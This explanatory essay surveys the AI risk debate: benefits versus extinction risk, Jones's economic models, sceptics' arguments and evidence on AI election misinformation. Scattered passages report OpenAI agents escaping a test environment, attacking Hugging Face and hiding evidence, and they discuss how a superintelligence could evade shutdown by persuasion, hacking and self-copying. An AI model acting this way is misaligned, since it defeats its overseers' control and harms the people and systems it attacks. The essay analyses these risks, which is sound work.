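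This is a useful account of how regulation can go wrong. It gives anyone drafting an AI law reason to ask which companies helped write it and whether small ones could comply. But it does not show that the danger is unreal, because people can profit from fear of a real danger, as sellers of fire insurance do. Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits.

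Motives matter when the only evidence is someone's word. If a chief executive would warn of danger whether or not it existed, the warning gives the public no information. But a motive cannot change what is in the records of 1,200 agents, which other researchers can check. Everyone's motives also have to face the same scrutiny. Jacobs notes that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen earns, and Andreessen ends his essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back AI engineers.

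Andreessen argues that the sincere believers, by contrast, have joined an apocalyptic cult. He compares them to earlier movements that expected a sudden transformation of the world followed by a purified society. Some AI activists do talk this way, but Andreessen also predicts "a material utopia" that neither Adam Smith nor Karl Marx dared to dream of, so this resemblance is poor evidence against either side. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that in the manifesto he also often dismisses critics as Luddites or communists and treats optimism as a moral duty.

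### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei expects benefits as large as those Andreessen expects, but he also believes the dangers are real. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes what powerful AI could do in five areas: biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and human meaning. He thinks AI could help cure most diseases, treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries.

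Amodei's best-known forecast is a "compressed 21st century". Lockwood's *From Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He is open to even more progress in that time, but he very much doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. The 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists, and he does not claim that it will be safe.

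Amodei writes that people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. He says he concentrates on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally good future. An AI system capable enough to do a century of biology in a decade could also do a great deal of damage. Similarly, the economist Charles Jones observes in an article from Stanford's business school that if AI greatly raises growth, the risk of extinction may also be real.

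Andreessen and Amodei differ less about what AI could do than about what might prevent it. Andreessen thinks fear and regulation stand in the way, while Amodei thinks an accident might. They also disagree about inequality. Amodei expects that sharing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort, whereas Andreessen leaves it to the market. Like Andreessen, Amodei has a financial interest in AI, because he runs a company that sells it.

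### What chance of extinction is worth taking?

If AI's benefits and dangers come together, it makes sense to ask how much danger the benefits are worth. Jones (2023) built two simple economic models of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which was published in American Economic Review: Insights the following year. He wanted to find out which assumptions the answer to whether to stop AI depends on, rather than settle the question.

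Suppose that using AI raises consumption per person by a rate g each year, but with a yearly probability δ that everyone dies. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. It is worth using AI for another year as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, against the usual 2 percent, and that δ is 1 percent, a figure he admits is made up. People should then continue until v(c) reaches 10, because 1 percent times 10 equals 10 percent.

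How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops making life better. Economists describe this with a number, γ, which measures risk aversion. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With log utility, v(c) rises by the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 55) for v(c) to rise from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years at 10 percent annual growth. The chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three, and in this model that risk is worth taking. When γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, with today's consumption set at 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the acceptable chance is 2 percent.

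The result also depends heavily on δ, the yearly danger. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss (2 percent times 6, or 12 percent) exceeds the gain, and people should stop at once, even with log utility.

Jones adds that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra income does more for them. By that reasoning, billionaires should be among the most cautious people in the debate, but Andreessen is not, presumably because he thinks the risk is close to zero.

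#### Longer lives

In the second model, society takes a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either everyone dies at once or growth speeds up. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years, and an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

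| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little when γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or more. At γ = 2, life in America today scores 6 on a utility scale whose maximum is 7, and ordinary growth would close part of that gap anyway. Longer lives matter much more, because people can compare the risk of dying in a catastrophe directly with the risk of dying from a disease such as cancer. At γ = 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of catastrophe of about 26 percent, even with no extra growth.

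Concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. If AI also lengthens lives, future people benefit too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. That figure depends partly on a population that grows faster for ever. In another example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

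The strongest case for taking risks with AI rests on medicine, where Andreessen's argument about delay is most persuasive. But Jones assumes, rather than forecasts, that AI halves the death rate. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree.

A more serious limitation is that society in these models either uses AI or does without it, while most people who want a slowdown want to use it later. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause for safety research, and growth from other sources, to Jones's simple model. Including this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people could become richer without AI. Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until researchers can lower the risk.

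Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people would die because of a pause. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, each year of delay would mean extra deaths equal to 0.5 percent of the population, or 40 million in a world of 8 billion. People who call for a pause seldom mention these deaths. But counting only those 8 billion lives, a one-year pause is still worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Andreessen would say that no pause could do that, because the risk is already close to zero.

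### What executives argued in 2026

Business leaders outside the AI companies now repeat Amodei's forecast, sometimes without its conditions. In *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Dan Schulman, chief executive of the telecoms company Verizon, expects artificial general intelligence within 18 months and a century of progress within the next five to ten years. Schulman counts those five to ten years from now, whereas Amodei counted them from the arrival of powerful AI.

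Amazon founder Jeff Bezos went further at a Paris conference in June, saying that he totally disagreed with people who think AI will make humans redundant and that it would instead create a labour shortage, according to Nairametrics' *AI will cause labour shortage, not job losses* (2026). He argued that people have "endless" things to do and that AI will lower the barriers that stop them. Andreessen likewise quotes the economist Milton Friedman on endless human wants. But endless work creates a labour shortage only if employers need people to do it, and Bezos, who has his own AI start-up, did not explain why they would.

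Demographics, rather than AI, may cause a labour shortage. In CBS News' *The U.S. labor market may soon face a new crisis*, the demographer Steven Ruggles predicts that the American labour force will shrink by 2.7 million, or 1.3 percent, between 2030 and 2040, as baby boomers retire and fewer young people replace them. If employers run short of workers in the 2030s, Bezos will probably claim to have been right, and it will be hard to tell whether AI contributed to the shortage.

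In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied to Amodei's call to pace the development of the most capable AI. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his view that each company has both the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it. He argued that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

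Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators and urged other companies to follow Meta in using most of their computing power for products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, so he was not dismissing the danger. He disagreed with Amodei about whether companies need to coordinate. The Muse delay is good evidence that one company can wait on its own, but it doesn't show that a company would wait if it expected to lose its lead.

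Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is the same whether a disaster would cost twice that amount or a hundred times, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, went further the same week. He called safety an engineering matter and argued that people can control AI because they build it, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said companies should not release products unless they are confident the products are safe, and that the market would hold them to account. But OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face and did not control them. The attack also happened during an internal test, so customers could not hold OpenAI to account by rejecting a product.

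## What do the sceptics argue?

Andreessen's utopia and Bostrom's catastrophe both depend on AI systems far more powerful than today's. Sceptics doubt that such systems are coming soon, that they would change the world quickly, or that the people who talk about them are honest with the public. A person can hold any of these doubts without the others, and the best-known sceptics disagree on much.

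The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna consider "AI" a marketing term and superintelligence a sales pitch. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect very capable AI but think it will spread over decades, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn readers against taking them for "AI skeptics".

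| | Can language models reach human-level intelligence? | How much will AI change the economy? | What is the main danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No, that needs another kind of AI | A great deal, once that kind exists | A few companies control AI |
| Marcus | Not without help from other methods | Less than investors expect, for now | People rely on or misuse unreliable systems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | It matters less than how people use them | Profoundly, but over decades | Accidents, misuse and inequality |
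| Bender and Hanna | No, and the question itself misleads | It will mostly make jobs and services worse | Companies gain power over workers and the public |

### Are language models a dead end?

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that LeCun still sees no viable path from language models to human-level intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, then left to co-found a company that develops a different kind of AI, so he has a financial as well as a reputational interest in being right.

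One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what a small child knows about the physical world. He thinks a machine needs a "world model" to predict the effects of its actions and plan accordingly. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

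His other reason is that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course and nothing ever brings it back. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that each token takes an answer off course, is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37 percent of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent of the time. AI systems should therefore almost always fail at long tasks. METR tests this fairly directly by estimating the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that length grows from a few minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's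 Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that models can't correct their own mistakes, and they evidently correct many of them.

An AI agent that succeeds half the time is still far too unreliable for a payroll or a hospital. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind accuracy.

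Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, work well on cases similar to those they learned from but badly on unfamiliar ones. He wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Although he doubts what AI can do, he is still concerned about it, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter.

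A test called ARC-AGI-3 directly tests for the weakness Marcus describes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built game-like environments for it without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

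On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages what it can remember. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with memory features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI announced that its model had saturated the test. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair comparison and does not claim that the model is AGI. The Next Web (2026) took the sceptical side in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

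Marcus could fairly say that a harness is conventional software, and that he always thought neural networks would need some. But if better memory management can raise a score from 63 percent to nearly 100, what the models lacked was not very hard to add. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models fail on anything unfamiliar.

Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he still disputes that description of GPT-6 Astra, and games on a screen are indeed a narrow sample of what people do. In 2022 he listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. One was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that prediction looks safe. Another was to translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. That prediction looks less safe, since in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased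 model, many with machine-checkable proofs.

Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about human-level intelligence, that would not settle the question of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without such intelligence, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) complained afterwards that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. LeCun also expects human-level AI to arrive by another route, so his argument only postpones the question.

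### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy. They object to treating it as a separate species that will decide its own future.

Their main premise is that AI has effects only when people use it, and that several slow steps come first. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after OpenAI added its "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent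 of users chose one on a given day.

A leap on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not evidence against these sceptics, who say the same about new breakthroughs in general. This makes their view hard to test with the numbers that AI companies like to publish, but it also implies other predictions, some of which can now be tested.

#### Adoption and software jobs

Of the sceptics' predictions, slow adoption has held up best. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's business survey rose gradually, from 18 to 22 percent over eight months. The 3.7 percent figure for September 2023 is not directly comparable because it came from a narrower question. If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But adoption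 seldom follows a straight line, and the survey counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that uses AI agents to do its accounts.

Software engineering is a harder test, because AI has gone further there than anywhere else. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that AI already writes most code and that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He describes their work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, writing the code, but people still have to decide what is worth building, check the result, fit it into a customer's systems and answer for it.

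The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, objected that today's companies keep people in the outer layers because they were built around people, and that a company designed around AI from the start might not. The current figures don't rule this out. Total employment can also hide losses among beginners, such as the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

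#### Persuasion and self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests. That would defend the prediction as worded, but do little to defend the underlying idea that AI could be only slightly more persuasive than the best humans.

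Another dispute is about recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, which describes superintelligence arriving within a few years, regards it as the crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their essay. They later explained that a system can't overcome external obstacles by redesigning itself, and that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement. In a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if they are mistaken about that.

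The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic judged that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list this work in *At a glance*, an index of their essays, under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which limits the claim to current agents.

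#### Control and misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about safety is separate from their argument about the economy, and the past year's events have weakened it more. In the 2025 guide they wrote that people could control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this did not "even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's agents have since escaped a test environment, so control is evidently harder in practice than the guide suggested, though the test was careless and ordinary engineering might have been enough. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote more than 13,000 words on the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, presenting their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

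Misuse raises a different difficulty. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts that it will change employment slowly, but he thinks its dangers justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Slow adoption offers no reassurance about misuse, because criminals can use AI without the reorganisation that companies need.

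Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their case against Thompson depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They favour resilience, or preparing society to withstand attacks, over rules that keep capable models out of circulation. States could restrict nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. They argue that a government could make restrictions last only by gaining ever more power over what people may research and publish.

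A few months may be what defenders need, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could give them that time. They also admit that the US government has been reluctant to fund resilience. If that continues, the choice may be between restrictions and doing very little.

Other critics object to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that the advanced systems in the essay sound very close to AGI, which it would be strange to call normal. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that people like the essay because they want it to be true. That may well be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. A friendlier review in the legal journal Jotwell makes the useful point that an argument against drastic measures to control superintelligence does not extend to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

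### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

According to Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* explores AI hype, "whose interests it serves", and the harm it does.

Their first argument is about language. According to Voices of VR's summary of the book, companies use "AI" to sell technologies that have little in common, and people then credit the products with minds because the output reads as though a person had written it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others in 2021, had made the related argument that a language model strings words together according to how they occur in its training data, without reference to meaning.

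The sceptics also criticise both optimists and pessimists. In an interview with KQED, Bender and Hanna argue that AI's boosters and doomers are alike because both assume that enormously powerful AI is inevitable. Either story flatters the companies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that the story makes the people who build the technology look like the only ones who can protect everyone else from it.

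These critics say the story leaves out the people AI is already harming. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT would learn not to produce them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that identify a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misidentified the sex of 35 percent of dark-skinned women, while none misidentified more than 1 percent of light-skinned men.

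Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go furthest. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from 20th-century eugenics, such as ranking people by intelligence and perfecting humanity. Some of this history is uncomfortable for people in those movements, but the origin of a belief does not make it false. Wiener and Turing also worried about machines escaping control well before most of these movements existed.

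The paper also contains a better argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose. They cannot test a system this way if it is supposed to do anything, because nobody can list the conditions in which it has to work. Gebru and Torres therefore prefer narrow systems with stated uses. People who fear a loss of control could fully agree with this argument.

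Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* is an outdated account of what AI can do. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, objects that the book describes the systems of 2020 and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the tools they write about. The reviewer sums up their view as being that AI is "mostly useless", but a mostly useless technology would not have found its way out of OpenAI's test environment.

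The sceptics' claims about power have held up better. In September 2026 President Trump urged the UN General Assembly to call AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms distort how people understand these systems and misdirect public concern and the law. A president who describes a technology as a prize has surely made its hazards harder to discuss. However, Anthropic's decision to delay its own next model suggests that the warnings are not only a sales pitch.

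The two halves of the book are separable, and the half about power might even be stronger without the half about uselessness. An employer who wants to replace staff or watch them more closely gains more from a machine that works. (Whether talk of extinction actually draws attention away from present harms is a further question, which needs evidence about attention.)

### Is the real danger human frailty?

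Sceptics of all these kinds often say that we should worry about people, not machines. Until recently, few philosophers had examined this reply with any care. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from interviews and opinion pieces. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not a panel of neutrals, but they set out their premises where anyone can check them:

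- AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human frailty, such as greed, carelessness or belief in hype.
- So people can reduce the threat by reducing the frailty.
- They have good reasons to do that anyway.
- So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The last step of this argument is the weakest. Even if every danger stems from frailty, people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter most. They could also do both kinds of work at once, unless somebody shows that this would take too many resources.

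Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise too. Several research groups might each work carefully and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can reasonably answer that failing to coordinate is itself a human frailty, but if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and gives no guidance about what to do.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they think people would probably get only one attempt at stopping a dangerous superintelligence. They add that people may not be able to overcome their frailties well enough. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

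The Hugging Face attack is a fair test of the argument. OpenAI had removed safeguards, accidentally set impossible tasks and failed to monitor its test system, all of which are human failings. But finding out what the agents had done required researchers who had spent years studying the possibility that AI systems would cheat and hide the evidence. Sceptics who make this argument call that sort of work unnecessary.

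A sceptic who says there is little need to study takeover could fall back on a weaker claim, that the next million pounds would do more good if spent on inspectors and security staff. This may well be true, but nobody has yet produced the figures on costs and results to support it.

### Could people stop at a checkpoint?

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument of sceptics who accept that superintelligence is possible and might have goals opposed to ours, but who think people would have many opportunities to stop it. These sceptics say that to miss every one, people would have to build the system, give it control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and then fail to switch it off.

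The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people, because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips. Butler made the same point in 1863. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

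Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless, because it would by definition exceed people in almost every domain, including planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into whatever they withheld and leave copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

Sceptics can reasonably reply that a system defined as better than people at everything is unstoppable by definition, so the dispute is about whether such a system could exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea, and that the limits on what AI can do lie largely outside the AI. Stolen money alone would not enable an AI to run a chip factory, and the largest models need data centres that are hard to hide. Schmidt's question has held up less well. OpenAI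 took days to notice what its agents had done, and those agents were nowhere near superintelligent. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, although he had malicious use in mind.

As Swoboda and colleagues say, the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. It requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. But new abilities have repeatedly surprised developers, who still understand little of what happens inside their models, and no AI company agreed to join the pause proposed in 2023.

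The number of checkpoints also matters less than it appears to. If five independent checkpoints each had an even chance of stopping a dangerous project, the project would get through about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But if one cause, such as fear of a rival, decided whether people ignored all five, the project would get through half the time.

Sceptics can point to evidence that Swoboda and colleagues did not have. In 2026 Meta held back its Muse model for several months and Anthropic delayed its next one, so companies sometimes stop without being forced to. But each acted alone, for a limited time and on its own judgement of the danger. For a checkpoint to save humanity, every company capable of building the system would have to stop there, including any that believes it is about to be overtaken.

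## Has AI-made misinformation done what was feared?

Nobody needs a superintelligence to fake a recording of a politician. Cheap tools can already do it, and voters have been through several rounds of elections since those tools appeared, so this fear can be compared with what happened. It is a chain of five claims:

- AI makes false content cheaper to produce.
- People therefore produce more of it.
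- More people see it.
- More of them believe it.
- They vote or act differently as a result.

The harm a false story does depends on how many people see it, how many of those believe it and how many believers act on it. Suppose that in an election with 10 million voters, 2 percent see a false story, 5 percent of those believe it and 10 percent of the believers change their vote. The story changes 1,000 votes. If AI lets forgers produce ten times as many stories, and ten times as many voters see one, 10,000 votes change. But if most of the extra stories go unseen and the audience grows by only a fifth, the total is 1,200.

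George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, so even 1,200 votes would have been enough to change the result. AI-made misinformation could therefore decide an occasional very close election while having almost no influence on elections in general, though most of the forecasts were for a far larger effect.

### The forecasts for 2024

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots and image generators became widely available. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a warning that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. The World Economic Forum listed misinformation and harmful effects of AI among the severe risks of the next two years.

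Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, had doubted these forecasts before the elections, so they had a position to defend when they reviewed the results. But others changed their minds, including an expert working group whose participants all admitted afterwards that they had expected AI to play a bigger role in 2024.

### What researchers found afterwards

Researchers and fact-checkers in several countries estimated how much of the misleading or viral material they examined came from AI. The table gives figures that Simon and Altay collected.

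| Place | Material examined | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content reviewed by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

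The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for viral AI-made disinformation and deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video of people saying or doing things they did not). It confirmed 16 cases in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these had meaningfully affected the results, but it did find that people had caused other harm by using AI to stir up hatred of politicians and confuse voters.

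AI had made forgery cheaper by 2024, but it was already cheap. In 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk, and it spread widely without help from AI. Putting a false caption on an old photograph costs nothing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in late 2024 from 78 election deepfakes that the magazine Wired had collected from around the world. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replicate without AI.

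Slovakia is the case people cite most often against this view. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording went viral in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and his pro-Russian rival won. Nobody knows how Slovaks would have voted without the recording, though the timing is suspicious. The researchers Nadal and Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay cite, argue that existing distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain both why the clip spread and why the rival won.

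### Why mass persuasion is hard

Simon and Altay think AI-made misinformation usually has little effect because few people see it. Voters have limited time, and during a campaign they already receive more messages than they can take in. Most people rely on a few sources they trust, and those who consume a lot of false content tend to go looking for it, so an extra million false articles make little difference to either group.

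Using AI to make a fake more realistic does not make its source more trusted. In *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their argument, Simon and Altay point out that a blurry smartphone video shared by the BBC has far more impact than a sharp one shared by an ordinary user. They make an exception for subjects with little reliable information, where a fake has less competition. A council election in a town without a newspaper might be an example.

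Believing a message, or at least seeing it, also changes votes less often than people assume. Political scientists have tested this mostly with campaign advertising:

- Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on advertising and personal contact in American elections. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.
- Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 online adverts each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout.
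- A third team removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. It found no effect on their turnout, their knowledge or their opinion of the candidates.

This is strong evidence that ordinary campaign messages have little effect, but only indirect evidence about forgeries. An advert usually repeats what voters have already heard, whereas a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe would seem to tell them something new. Averages can also hide a strong effect on a small group.

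Misinformation can contribute to violence as well as affect votes. After a teenager killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false posts claiming that he was an asylum seeker helped to set off riots in several towns within days. But the key falsehood was an invented name, which people can make up without AI, so the riots are poor evidence that AI is what makes misinformation dangerous.

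### Are visible deepfakes the wrong measure?

The figures for 2024 include only content that somebody noticed, chose to check and recognised as AI-made. Text is the easiest content to produce with a language model and the hardest to trace, so the true share is probably higher than in the table, by an unknown amount.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. The operatives also got around Simon and Altay's point about reputation by borrowing the reputation of real newspapers. OpenAI could detect the operation because it runs ChatGPT. If the operatives had run a freely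 downloadable model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no records to examine.

The other objection is that one election cycle proves little. The video generators of 2024 were crude, and campaigns had hardly begun to use them. Slower changes, such as people getting their news from chatbots instead of newspapers, could take a decade to affect politics.

Simon and Altay largely accept this. They say that researchers need much better data, and that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. They add that if AI had swayed voters en masse, even poor data would show traces of it, such as gaps between polls and results. That seems right for an effect that large, but a shift of half a percentage point would be indistinguishable from normal polling error.

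### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Counts of deepfakes also don't measure a chatbot's ability to answer each person's objections, which may be AI's most unusual ability. A poster or a fake video delivers the same message to everyone.

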